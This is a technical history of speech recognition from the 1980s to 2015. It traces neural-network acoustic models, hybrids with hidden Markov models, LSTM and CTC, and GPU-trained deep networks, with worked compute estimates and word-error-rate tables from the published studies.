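Whether the accuracy gains were "limited" depends on the test. On read speech, errors fell fivefold in five years, which is a large gain even if data and faster experiments account for part of it. On telephone speech, errors fell 11% between two evaluations and later another 21% with a much larger training set, which is modest for such elaborate methods. "Limited" is a fair description of the telephone results, though the gains from each method added up. Without the later passes, Cambridge's 2000 system would have made about 50% more errors.

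Speed and accuracy gains are not fully separate, since a faster method lets a developer use a wider beam or a more detailed model in the same time. In Woszczyna's beam experiment, 2.3 times as much computing nearly halved the errors near real time. At Cambridge's real-time factor of 190, extra decoding time reduced errors very little. Customers with desktop computers were therefore short of computing in a way that the best research systems were not, at least when decoding.

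*State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* said that limited computing had held back segment models and neural networks. Both relaxed the HMM's assumptions but had brought only small improvements by then.

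## Neural networks for speech before 2009

Researchers had built most parts of the later deep learning systems well before 2009. By 1990 they had trained neural networks to recognise speech sounds, connected them to hidden Markov models and tried recurrent versions, which carry information forward from earlier frames. In the late 1990s, a group in Berkeley found that larger networks trained on more speech made fewer errors. But the largest network took three weeks to train on a specialised machine, and the best GMM systems were still more accurate.

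A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and converts the sum into an output between fixed limits. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a training method called backpropagation. It works backwards from the errors in the output to find how each weight should change. The training program then adjusts every weight slightly and repeats the process many times.

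### Time-delay networks

A plain network that has learned to recognise the start of a "b" in the fifth frame of its input may miss the same sound in the seventh. A time-delay network avoids this problem by applying the same weights at every position. Waibel, Hanazawa and colleagues (1987) introduced the design at ATR, a Japanese research laboratory, and described it in the journal paper *Phoneme Recognition Using Time-Delay Neural Networks* (1989).

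Their network distinguished the consonants b, d and g. Its input was 15 frames of speech, or 150 milliseconds, with 16 measurements per frame. Each of the eight units in the first layer took three neighbouring frames, so it needed 48 weights, and the program applied it at 13 positions along the input. Each of the three units in the next layer took five frames of the first layer's output. The final layer added up the evidence for each consonant over time. Because each unit used the same weights at every position, the network had only about 500 separate weights to learn.

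On 1,946 test examples from three speakers, the network was right 98.5% of the time and the best of several HMMs 93.7%, so the network made about a quarter as many errors. The task was easy for both methods because professional announcers read single words, people had marked the consonants by hand, and each speaker had a separate model. As in IBM's early system, the HMM replaced each frame with the nearest of 256 standard sounds, so the experiment did not compare the network with a GMM. Waibel and colleagues warned that the network and the HMM used different measurements of the sound, and that they could not say how much of the gain this explained.

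Training the network took several days on a four-processor Alliant supercomputer, which ran the program about nine times as fast as a VAX 8600, a large computer of the time. Training the HMM took about an hour on a VAX 8700. If the two VAX models were similarly fast, the network needed a few hundred times as much computing to train. One run made 35,000 passes, most of them through 780 examples. The forward calculation took about 6,100 multiplications per example, so the whole run needed at most about 10¹² operations. The trained network could recognise sounds faster than real time on a personal computer.

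Waibel and colleagues thought a shortage of computing might already have held back neural networks for speech by forcing researchers to take shortcuts. They considered the poor handling of timing in most earlier designs a more serious problem.

Larger vocabularies required networks that could recognise every phone. Training one big network took too long, so the developers trained small ones on groups of phones and then joined them. Waibel reports in *Connectionist Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* that such a system, again with a separate model for each speaker, recognised 98% of isolated words from a 500-word vocabulary and 92.6% from a 5,000-word vocabulary. The developers had also shifted the training examples slightly in time, which reduced the network's rate of false phone detections from 62.2% to 23.2%.

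### Combining networks with HMMs

Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan used a network to replace only the GMM, and kept the HMM to handle timing and the search over words. The network takes several frames of sound and outputs the probability of each state q given the sound x, or P(q|x). An HMM needs the reverse, P(x|q). By Bayes' rule,

P(x|q) / P(x) = P(q|x) / P(q).

The prior P(q) is the share of training frames that belong to state q. P(x) is the same for every state, so the recogniser can ignore it and use each network output divided by the state's prior in place of the GMM's score.

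Suppose the network gives silence a probability of 0.6 and the sound "th" 0.3. Suppose also that silence makes up 30% of the training frames and "th" 1%. Dividing each probability by the matching share, or prior, gives 2 for silence and 30 for "th". Silence had the higher probability only because it is common, and the HMM now gets a score for "th" that is 15 times the score for silence. According to Waibel, this division significantly improved recognition.

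The network had several theoretical advantages over a GMM. It did not require features to be uncorrelated or to follow bell curves. It was trained to separate the right phone from the wrong ones, which GMM systems could do only with methods that needed a lot of computation, such as MMI. It could also take nine frames at once, so it used some of the dependence between neighbouring frames that an HMM does not model.

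In *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, Morgan and Bourlard trained networks on 100 German sentences from one speaker and tested them on another 100. The networks had to classify each frame as one of 50 phones.

| Classifier | Frames of input | Correct on training speech | Correct on test speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 5 hidden units | 9 | 62.8% | 54.2% |
| Network, 20 hidden units | 9 | 75.7% | 62.7% |
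| Network, 50 hidden units | 9 | 73.7% | 60.6% |
| Network, 200 hidden units | 9 | 86.7% | 59.6% |
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 45.9% | 44.8% |
| Bayes | 1 | 53.8% | 53.0% |

The best network was clearly more accurate than the two conventional classifiers, but those classifiers used only one frame, because a table covering every combination of nine frames would have been too large. Networks with more than 20 hidden units, which are the units between the input and the output, did worse on new speech because they had begun to learn details of the training sentences. Morgan and Bourlard reduced this problem by checking accuracy on separate speech during training and stopping when it no longer improved.

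Their training set had only 26,767 frames, or about four and a half minutes of speech at 100 frames a second. The Berkeley group's later experiments, with about 1,200 times as many frames, suggested that large networks were worth the computing, though this experiment alone would have led to the opposite conclusion.

Other laboratories adopted the hybrid design. *Combining neural networks and hidden Markov models* describes how the research institute SRI added a network to DECIPHER, its HMM recogniser, and extended the method to phones in context. The extension removed one of the main differences between hybrids and GMM systems.

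### Robinson's recurrent network

At Cambridge University, Tony Robinson used a recurrent network instead of one with a fixed window. At each frame, a recurrent network takes the new features and a list of numbers it computed at the previous frame. It outputs phone probabilities and a new list for the next frame. The list can therefore hold information from any earlier point in the recording. Robinson and Fallside (1990), in *A Recurrent Error Propagation Network Speech Recognition System*, trained such a network on TIMIT, a collection of read sentences in which people had marked every phone. The training program passed the error signal backwards from later frames to earlier ones.

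By September 1992, Robinson had results on Resource Management for speakers who were not in the training data. Robinson (1994) concluded that recurrent networks were "competitive with traditional means" of estimating phone probabilities on both TIMIT and Resource Management. This was a good result for a method that had received little development, but it gave laboratories with a working GMM system little reason to switch.

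The networks were also small. *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* (Robinson, Cook and colleagues, 2000) describes a later version that carried 256 numbers from frame to frame and had about 80,000 parameters, about a hundredth as many as the GMM system used earlier to count operations. At 62.5 frames a second, the rate the group used for broadcast news, one of these networks needed about 10 million operations per second of speech, about 1/150 of the number needed to compute every score in that GMM system. Decoding took little computing even when Robinson's team combined several networks, but training took a lot.

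### The Berkeley machines

Morgan's group at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) in Berkeley built its own computers for training networks. The Ring Array Processor, from around 1990, linked signal-processing chips made by Texas Instruments. The Cambridge group trained its recurrent networks on a version with 28 chips, each capable of 33 million operations a second, for a theoretical maximum of about 0.9 billion. These networks carried only 256 numbers from frame to frame because the machine had limited memory.

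A later ICSI machine, SPERT-II, used a chip that applied the same operation to many numbers at once. According to Robinson and colleagues, the group's largest run made about 10¹⁵ parameter updates in 21 days, which is about 550 million updates a second. At 6 operations per update, the hardware sustained about 3.3 billion operations a second. A good workstation of the early 1990s, at the round figure of 10 million operations a second used earlier, would have needed about 19 years for the same run, and one ten times as fast would have needed almost two years.

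With these machines, researchers responded to scarce computing by trying to obtain more of it, whereas BBN had chosen to improve its software.

### Ellis and Morgan's experiment on size

In *Size matters*, Ellis and Morgan (1999) used this computing power to measure how accuracy depended on the size of a network and the amount of training speech. The speech came from American radio and television news. Every network had a single hidden layer, nine frames of input and 54 outputs, one for each phonetic category.

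In the main experiment, Robinson and colleagues trained a network for every combination of four sizes (500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 hidden units) and four amounts of speech (9.25, 18.5, 37 and 74 hours). The 16 error rates were all between 32 and 44%, with significant gains over the whole range when size and data grew together. In a September 1998 talk, Ellis (1998) gave rounded figures for two networks. One with 200,000 parameters and 4 million training frames had a WER of 40%, and another with 800,000 parameters and 16 million frames had a WER of 33%. He gave a training time of 11 days on special hardware.

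Between those two networks, training compute grew 16-fold and errors fell by 17.5%, or about 5% for each doubling of compute. At that rate, halving the errors would have taken about 14 doublings, or roughly 20,000 times as much compute. This estimate is based on only two networks and assumes the gains would have continued at the same rate. Even so, enlarging this kind of network took a lot of extra compute for each improvement in accuracy.

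The grid also allowed comparisons between networks that took the same amount of computation to train. Training a network with 1,000 hidden units on 74 hours of speech takes about as many operations as training one with 4,000 units on 18.5 hours, if both use the same number of passes through the data. With 13 features per frame, the small network would have nearly 100 training frames per parameter and the large one about 6. A network with 2,000 units and 37 hours lies between them, at about 24. Ellis and Morgan found that, for a given training time, the best ratio was about 25 training frames per parameter.

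Another series of networks used different features, with 28 numbers per frame, designed to cope with echoes and poor sound. Ellis (1998), in *Broadcast News*, gives the WER of each network alone and combined with the Cambridge recurrent networks.

| Hidden units | Training speech | Version of frame labels | Training time | WER alone | WER in combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 hours | 1 | 4 days | 39.4% | 29.9% |
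| 2,000 | 37 hours | 2 | 4 days | 38.6% | 30.4% |
| 4,000 | 74 hours | 2 | 7 days | 35.3% | 29.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 hours | 4 | 21 days | 31.6% | 26.8% |

The frame labels used in training specify which phone each frame belongs to. An existing recogniser produced them, and the group replaced them with better ones as its systems improved. In the controlled comparison in the top two rows, switching from the old labels to the new ones lowered the network's own WER by 0.8 points.

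Ellis and Morgan report that doubling both network size and data brought diminishing returns for the largest systems. In the table, however, the last doubling cut errors by 10% and the one before it by 9%. The largest network also used labels that had been through two more rounds of improvement, which probably exaggerated the benefit of the last doubling.

The largest network had about 2.5 million parameters and 32 million training frames. The formula for training compute gives

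6 × 2.5 million × 32 million ≈ 4.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per pass.

The reported 10¹⁵ parameter updates imply about 12 passes, so the whole run took about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. The method used earlier to estimate GMM training gives about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations for 142 hours of speech. Training the network therefore took six or seven times as much compute as training a large GMM system, a much smaller disadvantage than Waibel's network had in the 1980s.

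This network had 13 training frames per parameter, about half the ratio that Ellis and Morgan recommended. Under their rule, the same compute would have been used to train about 1.8 million parameters on 200 hours of speech. The official training set contained 142 hours, so the group was by then short of transcribed speech as well as computing. However, the best ratio may have been different for the new features.

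Ellis and Morgan wrote that they continued "to be surprised that such a simple system works as well as it does".

### The 1998 broadcast news evaluation

The Berkeley and Cambridge groups and partners including Sheffield University entered the government's 1998 broadcast news evaluation as the SPRACH project. *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort* (Ellis, 1998) lists the results on the two halves of the test.

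| Entrant | WER, first half | WER, second half |
|---|---|---|
| LIMSI | 13.8% | 13.3% |
| Cambridge's GMM group | 14.2% | 13.5% |
| IBM | 14.5% | 12.4% |
| BBN | 15.2% | 14.2% |
| Dragon | 15.7% | 13.4% |
| Philips and Aachen | 18.5% | 16.8% |
| SPRACH (networks) | 21.7% | 20.0% |
| SRI | 22.1% | 20.1% |
| OGI and Fonix | 27.9% | 23.6% |

SPRACH made about 50% more errors than the GMM group at Cambridge. This compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much worse the networks themselves were. Robinson and colleagues mostly used one state per phone and no phonetic context, because their networks worked best with fewer states than GMM systems used. The leading groups had also put much of their effort into adapting to speakers and recording conditions. In his September talk, Ellis estimated that such methods typically cut WER by 10 to 20%. Even a 20% cut would have brought SPRACH's first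 result to about 17.4%, still well behind the leaders.

Networks were easier to combine than whole recognisers because the program could average the logarithms of their phone probabilities at each frame before a single search. Robinson and colleagues found that adding networks, up to four, reduced errors by about 8% each time. On a half-hour development set, the recurrent networks had a WER of 27.2% and the 8,000-unit network 29.7%, but combining them lowered it to 25.4%. Nearly all of the gain came from poor recordings, and on clean studio speech the WER fell only from 14.4% to 14.3%.

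### The LSTM and connectionist temporal classification

Speech systems took years to benefit fully from three inventions that later became important.

| Invention | Year | What it does | When it first led a major speech test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1986 | Calculates how each weight affects the error | By 2007 on TIMIT, 2012 on Switchboard |
| Long short-term memory (LSTM) | 1997 | Lets a recurrent network keep information over many frames | 2013 on TIMIT |
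| Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) | 2006 | Trains a network from transcripts without frame labels | 2014 on the full Hub5'00 test |

The Switchboard date in the table refers to the deep networks that outperformed the best GMM systems. The CTC date refers to Deep Speech, a recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu.

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the LSTM to fix a weakness of ordinary recurrent networks. During training, the error signal passes back through every frame, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, after 100 frames, or one second of speech, the signal has shrunk to 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003 of its original size. The network then learns almost nothing about how an early sound affects a later one. An LSTM stores information in memory cells. In the version now common, a cell's value c at frame t is

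c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t g_t,

where g is the new information and f and i are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each frame. When f is 1 and i is 0, the cell keeps its value unchanged for as long as necessary, and the error signal passes back through it without shrinking.

Alex Graves and colleagues developed CTC so that a network could learn from a transcript alone. The hybrid systems needed a label for every frame, which an existing recogniser had to produce. With CTC, the network outputs either a symbol or a "blank" at each frame. The program merges repeated symbols and then removes the blanks. For a three-frame recording of "no", five outputs give the right answer: n-n-o, n-o-o, n-o-blank, n-blank-o and blank-n-o.

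Suppose the network gives these probabilities.

| Symbol | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| o | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| blank | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The five outputs then have probabilities of 0.108, 0.108, 0.054, 0.144 and 0.054, for a total of 0.468. Training adjusts the weights to raise this total, so the network itself learns where each sound occurs. The program computes the total without listing every output, using forward and backward passes like those in HMM training.

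*Phoneme recognition in TIMIT with BLSTM-CTC* (2008) combined LSTM and CTC in one network that processed each recording forwards and backwards. Its phone error rate, which is calculated like WER but for phones, was 24.6%, about the same as that of the best earlier systems, each of which combined several classifiers. LSTMs took the lead on TIMIT, a small test, five years later.

### Why GMMs remained standard

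Neural networks rarely improved accuracy enough to justify replacing a working system. *Summary and Future Directions*, a book chapter by Microsoft researchers who helped develop the later deep networks, reports that hybrids struggled to beat even GMM systems that used ordinary training and modelled phones in context. After the mid-1990s, most researchers no longer considered them the right approach.

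GMM training was also much easier to split among ordinary computers. The forward-backward method processes each recording separately, so a laboratory with 100 workstations could split the recordings evenly among them and combine the totals at the end of each round. The network programs used by Morgan and Bourlard changed the weights after every training frame, so each step depended on the previous one.

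Waibel and colleagues updated the weights only after going through all their examples, which let them split the work among processors. They needed tens of thousands of passes, while ICSI's largest run took about 12. The tasks were too different for a fair comparison, but frequent updates usually let a network learn in far fewer passes. Developers therefore had to choose between a method that was easy to divide among machines and one that needed less computation.

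Slow training also limited the number of experiments. At 21 days per run, one machine could have trained the largest network only eight times during ICSI's six-month project. The group did most of its tests on smaller networks, where the benefits of size were harder to see.

The Microsoft researchers suggest that others may already have tried designs close to the deep networks that later succeeded, but lacked the computing and data to train them at a large enough size. This is plausible, but the chapter names no such attempt. Methods were also still improving. In 2009 Brian Kingsbury of IBM trained a hybrid to choose between whole word sequences, as the best GMM systems already did. Earlier hybrids had learned to classify single frames. According to *Summary and Future Directions*, the change reduced the WER from 34.0% to 27.7%. The GMM system was still more accurate, and Kingsbury's result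 attracted little attention at the time.

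## Deep networks trained on graphics processors

Between 2009 and 2012, neural networks with many layers began to replace Gaussian mixture models (GMMs) as the standard acoustic model. On the Switchboard half of Hub5'00, a deep network trained on 309 hours of speech had a WER of 16.1%, compared with 23.6% for a GMM system trained on the same recordings. The networks resembled the hybrids of the early 1990s but were much larger. Most groups trained them on graphics processors, chips designed to draw images that can apply the same arithmetic to many numbers at once.

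### The 2009 phone recogniser

The change began at the University of Toronto with TIMIT, the small collection of read sentences that Robinson had used in 1990. *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, a 2009 workshop paper by Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton, describes a network that takes 11 frames of sound and passes them through several hidden layers, usually of 2,048 units each. The network outputs a probability for each of 183 HMM states, three for each of 61 phones, and a Viterbi search then finds the best sequence of phones.

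The best network had a phone error rate of 23.0%, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier result the paper lists. Adding a second hidden layer reduced errors considerably, but beyond four layers the rate stayed between 23 and 24%. Networks with 1,024, 2,048 and 3,072 units per layer all had error rates of about 23.5%, perhaps because TIMIT's training set has only about three hours of speech.

Deep networks were hard to train from random starting weights, because the error signal could become very large or very small on its way back through the layers. The Toronto group therefore trained one layer at a time before using backpropagation. In this pretraining, the program computes a layer's hidden units h from its inputs v, reconstructs the inputs from the hidden units, and computes the hidden units again. It then changes the weight between input i and hidden unit j by

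Δw_ij = ε (⟨v_i h_j⟩ on real data − ⟨v_i h_j⟩ on reconstructions),

where ε is a small step size and the angle brackets mean an average. If two units are active together in 30% of real frames but only 20% of reconstructions, a step size of 0.01 raises the weight between them by 0.001. The first layer's outputs then become the training data for the second layer, and so on. None of this requires transcripts. At the end, the program adds an output layer and adjusts all the weights with backpropagation, using the correct state for each frame.

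One graphics processor in an Nvidia Tesla S1070 took about 5 minutes per pass through the training data when pretraining the largest networks, and 13 minutes with backpropagation. Those networks had about 30 million parameters and the training set had about 1.1 million frames, so the processor sustained roughly 260 billion operations a second. That is about 80 times the rate of SPERT-II, the machine the Berkeley group had built for its largest networks a decade earlier.

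The result did not yet show that networks were better than the best GMM systems, because at about the same time a GMM system that used phones in context and discriminative training reached 21.7% on TIMIT.

### From phones to telephone calls

In 2010, Microsoft and the Toronto group tried the method on spoken search queries from mobile phones, with 24 hours of training speech. According to *Summary and Future Directions*, a network with the 2009 design had an error rate of 37.3%, slightly worse than the 36.2% of a discriminatively trained GMM system. The researchers then changed the network's targets from the states of single phones to the shared states of phones in context, and the error rate fell to 30.1%. *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Dahl, Yu and colleagues, 2012) describes this design. The design attracted little attention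 at first, because the recordings were Microsoft's own and few researchers still believed in hybrids.

Switchboard provided the public test. *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* (Seide, Li and Yu, 2011) used 309 hours of calls and a network with seven hidden layers and 9,304 output states. Earlier hybrids usually had one or two hidden layers and an output for each phone. Researchers had long assumed that a network could not model thousands of states accurately, according to a short paper of the same title (Yu, Seide and Li, 2012).

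Everything else came from the HMM system. The recogniser still represented each phone in context with three states, grouped similar states with decision trees, used an n-gram language model and searched for the best path. It still divided each network output by the state's prior, as Bourlard and Morgan had done. Training also required a GMM system to label every frame. In the voice search experiments, networks trained on labels from a more accurate recogniser made fewer errors.

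*Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reprints a series of results on Hub5'00 that separates some of the sources of improvement. All the systems were trained on the same 309 hours of speech.

| Acoustic model | Parameters | WER |
|---|---|---|
| GMM, 40 curves per state | 29.4 million | 23.6% |
| Network, 1 hidden layer of 4,634 units, one frame of input | 43.6 million | 26.0% |
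| Same network, 11 frames of input | 45.1 million | 22.4% |
| Network, 7 hidden layers of 2,048 units, 11 frames | 45.1 million | 17.1% |
| Same network, frame labels updated | 45.1 million | 16.4% |
| Same network, small weights removed | 15.2 million | 16.1% |

With one frame of input, the single-layer network was worse than the GMM. Adding ten neighbouring frames cut its errors by 14% and increased its size by only 3%. Rearranging the same number of parameters into seven layers cut errors by another 24%. Training and decoding take about the same number of operations per parameter in both networks, so the improvement from adding layers was an algorithmic gain made with nearly the same amount of computing. However, the credit each step receives depends on the order of the steps, because a deep network may make better use of neighbouring frames than a shallow one.

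### Depth and width

Seide and colleagues also tested networks of different depths. The parameter counts below follow from the design, in which 11 frames of 39 features make 429 inputs and the last hidden layer connects to all 9,304 output states.

| Hidden layers | Units per layer | Parameters (millions) | WER on Hub5'00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | 20 | 24.2% |
| 2 | 2,048 | 24 | 20.4% |
| 3 | 2,048 | 28 | 18.4% |
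| 4 | 2,048 | 33 | 17.8% |
| 5 | 2,048 | 37 | 17.2% |
| 7 | 2,048 | 45 | 17.1% |
| 1 | about 16,000 | about 160 | 22.1% |

Going from one layer to seven took 2.3 times as many operations per frame and removed 29% of the errors. Making the single layer eight times as wide took eight times as many operations and removed only 9%. Most of the benefit of depth came from the first few extra layers, and the last two reduced the WER by 0.1 points.

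Ellis and Morgan's experiments in the 1990s varied only the width of a single layer and the amount of speech, so their finding that accuracy improved slowly with computing was partly a finding about shallow networks. A two-layer network would have taken little more computing than the single-layer ones they trained, but researchers had no dependable way to train much deeper networks before they began using pretraining and careful initial weights.

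### Results on five tasks

Hinton and colleagues, who worked at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, collected results from the three companies. They were therefore reporting on their own systems, though they had also built most of the GMM systems in the comparison.

| Task | Training hours | Deep network | GMM, same data | GMM, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, 2003 test | 309 | 18.5% | 27.4% | 18.6% (2,000 hours) |
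| Switchboard, Hub5'00 | 309 | 16.1% | 23.6% | 17.1% (2,000 hours) |
| Broadcast news | 50 | 17.5% | 18.8% | – |
| Bing voice search (sentence errors) | 24 | 30.4% | 36.2% | – |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | 12.3% | – | 16.0% (over 5,870 hours) |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 47.6% | 52.3% | – |

When trained on equal data, the networks made 32% fewer errors than the GMM systems on both Switchboard tests, 16% fewer on voice search, 9% fewer on YouTube and 7% fewer on broadcast news. The GMM systems for YouTube and broadcast news adapted to each speaker, but the one trained on 309 hours of Switchboard did not, and it decoded each recording in a single pass. The 32% reduction was therefore measured against a system that lacked some of the field's most effective refinements.

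In the column for larger training sets, the GMM system made more errors on Hub5'00 than the network trained on 309 hours, even with 2,000 hours of speech, speaker adaptation and several decoding passes. The network needed less than a sixth of the data to reach at least the same accuracy on this test, which is a large algorithmic gain in data efficiency.

*Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) reports Google's results. For the voice input network, Google used its existing recogniser to label the frames, then trained with backpropagation for only one full pass through the 5,870 hours. On YouTube, the GMM system had 17,552 states. An output layer of that size needed so much computation that Google used only 1,000 units in most of the network's hidden layers.

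### Computing for training and decoding

A set of 309 hours contains about 111 million frames. With 45 million parameters, the training formula gives

6 × 45 million × 111 million ≈ 3 × 10¹⁶ operations per pass.

One pass therefore took about five times as many operations as the whole 21-day run at Berkeley. A pass would have taken about three and a half months on SPERT-II, 95 years on the early 1990s workstation from the earlier example, and about 32 hours on the Toronto group's graphics processor at the speed it achieved on TIMIT.

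Hinton and colleagues reported that a graphics processor made training 10 to 100 times faster. The same pass would therefore have taken an ordinary processor two weeks to four months. Even on graphics processors, the largest networks trained slowly. A later Microsoft network with 157 million parameters took 59 days to train on a single server with a high-end Nvidia processor. At the same ratio, an ordinary processor would have needed about 1.6 to 16 years.

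The GMM took far less computing to train. Twenty rounds of training with 40 curves per state on 309 hours of speech took about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations by the counting method used earlier, excluding discriminative training. One training pass of the network took six times as many. The comparison therefore used equal data but unequal computing, although simply training the GMM for longer would not have made good use of the difference.

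Developers soon spread the work over several machines. *Summary and Future Directions* reports that Microsoft trained 3.3 times faster by having four graphics processors work on different layers at once. Google and IBM used clusters of ordinary processors instead. At Google, many copies of the network processed different recordings and sent their changes to a shared set of weights, though some changes were slightly out of date when they arrived. Graphics processors, however, made training deep networks affordable for a university group.

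Decoding was also slow at first. The seven-layer network needs about 9 billion operations per second of speech. Scoring every state of the GMM would take about 5.8 billion, but a GMM recogniser can skip most of its bell curves. A network uses nearly all its weights at every frame. A simple program running on one processor core took 3.89 seconds to compute the network's scores for one second of speech.

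Google reduced this to 0.21 seconds within months of the Switchboard result. Its program stored the weights as 8-bit numbers, processed several numbers per instruction, grouped frames and computed only the output scores that the search needed. IBM and Microsoft later saved more time by splitting large tables of weights into smaller ones. The table between the last hidden layer and the output states has 2,048 × 9,304, or about 19 million, weights. Two tables joined by a linear layer of 256 units can approximate it with about 2.9 million weights in total. Such approximations could cut decoding time by two-thirds.

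These were large gains in speed, like those of the early 1990s, and they came after researchers had found a more accurate method that was too slow to sell.

### The fate of pretraining

Pretraining was the most original part of the 2009 system, and Yu and colleagues credited it and affordable graphics processors with making deep networks possible. Later experiments showed that pretraining was often unnecessary. On TIMIT, it reduced the phone error rate of a six-layer network from 23.4% to 22.4%. On Switchboard, with a hundred times as much speech, it lowered WER by less than a percentage point, and by even less in networks with five or more hidden layers.

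Voice search gave a similar result. Doubling the speech used for pretraining from 24 to 48 hours, without adding transcripts, raised the share of correctly recognised queries only from 69.6% to 69.8%. Adding the transcripts as well raised it to 71.7%.

*New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition and Related Applications* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) concluded that when transcribed speech was plentiful, pretraining mainly gave the initial weights a suitable scale. Developers could do this more simply by carefully choosing the scale of the random initial weights. Pretraining remained useful when transcribed speech was scarce.

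The same paper explains why this took several years to discover. Training was so slow, even on graphics processors, that the early groups could not test which parts of the method mattered. They had relied on "a lot of intuitive guesses" to find any combination that worked. The shortage of computing delayed understanding of the method as well as its use.

By 2012, Hinton and colleagues attributed most of the improvement to using neighbouring frames and context-dependent states. Morgan and Bourlard had given their networks nine frames around 1990, and SRI had extended its hybrid to phones in context soon afterwards. But SRI did not use a single network with an output for each of thousands of shared states, and the depth experiments suggest that having several hidden layers was at least as important. In *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Maas, Qi and colleagues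 (2014) considered the new systems quite similar to the old hybrids, but typically with 10 to 100 times as many parameters. They also thought that limits on computing and training data had severely slowed research on the earlier networks.

Deep networks made some older refinements less valuable. *Feature engineering in context-dependent deep neural networks for conversational speech transcription* (Seide, Li and colleagues, 2011) found that several feature transformations developed for GMMs helped deep networks much less. The hidden layers could learn similar transformations themselves. Networks also did better with simpler features. On TIMIT, the error rate fell from 22.4% to 20.7% when a network used the energy in each frequency band instead of the usual compressed features, and eight layers instead of six. GMMs had needed the compressed features because they are less correlated.

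Discriminative training remained useful. In 2012, Kingsbury and colleagues at IBM trained a deep network to choose between whole word sequences, using the method that had attracted little notice in 2009. With the same 309 hours of speech, the WER on Hub5'00 fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. The best GMM system, which used several passes and adapted to each speaker, had a WER of 14.5%. The well-trained network made about 8% fewer errors than this fully developed GMM system, an advantage much smaller than a third, but it did not adapt to speakers and needed only one pass.

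### Larger networks and more speech

Maas and colleagues at Stanford University tested how far size alone would improve accuracy. They trained networks up to ten times as large as usual, first on about 300 hours of Switchboard and then on 2,100 hours that also included the Fisher collection of telephone calls. With 300 hours, the larger networks began to learn details of the training recordings that did not help on new calls. An earlier version of the work, *Increasing Deep Neural Network Acoustic Model Size for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition* (2014), reports that extra size improved accuracy on test calls only a little with the smaller training set but was worthwhile with the larger one. The benefit of a larger network therefore depended on the amount of training speech, as Ellis and Morgan had found with much smaller networks.

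More training speech did not improve every result. In a comparison compiled by Saon and colleagues, the Stanford system's WER on CallHome fell from 26.0% to 23.0% when the group added the Fisher calls, but its WER on the Switchboard half of Hub5'00 rose from 14.3% to 15.0%. This is possibly because some speakers appear in both Switchboard's training and test calls, which already favoured a system trained only on Switchboard. New recordings would then help more with CallHome, where the speakers were unfamiliar.

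Better designs could also make networks smaller. In 2014, Google replaced a deep network with 85 million parameters with an LSTM that had 13 million, and the WER on its voice search task fell from 10.4% to 9.7%. Google trained the LSTM on 3 million recordings, using hundreds of machines. The method dated from 1997, but these gains required computing that no speech group had then.

### IBM's 2015 system

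The IBM system that reached a WER of 8.0% on Hub5'00 combined many changes, and Saon and colleagues report most of them separately. The previous system, which reached 10.4%, was a joint network trained on 262 hours of speech, while the new one used 1,975 hours. In a comparison of networks trained on the larger set, doubling the number of context-dependent output states from 16,000 to 32,000 lowered the WER from 12.0% to 11.7%, and doubling it again raised it to 11.9%, so IBM chose 32,000 for the new system. IBM's GMM systems had not benefited from more than about 10,000 states, probably because each GMM state needs enough speech of its own, whereas a network's states share all its hidden layers.

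After discriminative training on the larger set, a plain deep network had a WER of 10.3%, a convolutional network 10.4%, and a recurrent network 9.9%. A convolutional network applies the same weights at different frequencies and times. Adding the recurrent and convolutional networks' scores gave a WER of 9.4%. Joining the two networks and training them further gave 9.3% on Switchboard and a larger improvement on CallHome. The remaining gains came from the language model.

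| Stage | Switchboard half | CallHome half |
|---|---|---|
| Joint recurrent and convolutional network, old language model | 9.3% | 15.6% |
| Larger n-gram model trained on more text | 8.8% | 15.3% |
| With a model that groups words into classes | 8.4% | 14.3% |
| With neural network language models | 8.0% | 14.1% |

The language models reduced errors on the Switchboard half by 14%. The new joint network had reduced them by only 11% from the previous best system, even with the extra speech. Saon and colleagues accordingly rank stronger language models as the most important improvement, followed by the joint network trained on the larger set and then a new type of hidden unit.

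The gain from language models was only partly algorithmic. The new n-gram model held 37 million word sequences instead of 4 million, and IBM built it from a wider range of text. The first step in the table also included a wider beam, which accounted for 0.1 to 0.2 of the 0.5 points. The gain from the new hidden units, which output the largest of several sums, is easier to attribute to the algorithm. On the same 262 hours of speech, with about the same number of parameters, they cut a deep network's WER from 11.9% to 11.0%.

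### Deep Speech 2

Baidu tried to remove the HMM altogether. Its first Deep Speech system, from 2014, used CTC to learn letters directly from transcripts, so it needed neither a pronunciation dictionary nor a label for each frame. In Saon and colleagues' comparison, Deep Speech trained on Switchboard and Fisher had the same WER on the Switchboard half of the test, 12.6%, as an HMM hybrid trained only on Switchboard. Deep Speech did better on the CallHome half, with 19.3% against the hybrid's 24.1%. In 2015, IBM's hybrid beat both systems on both halves.

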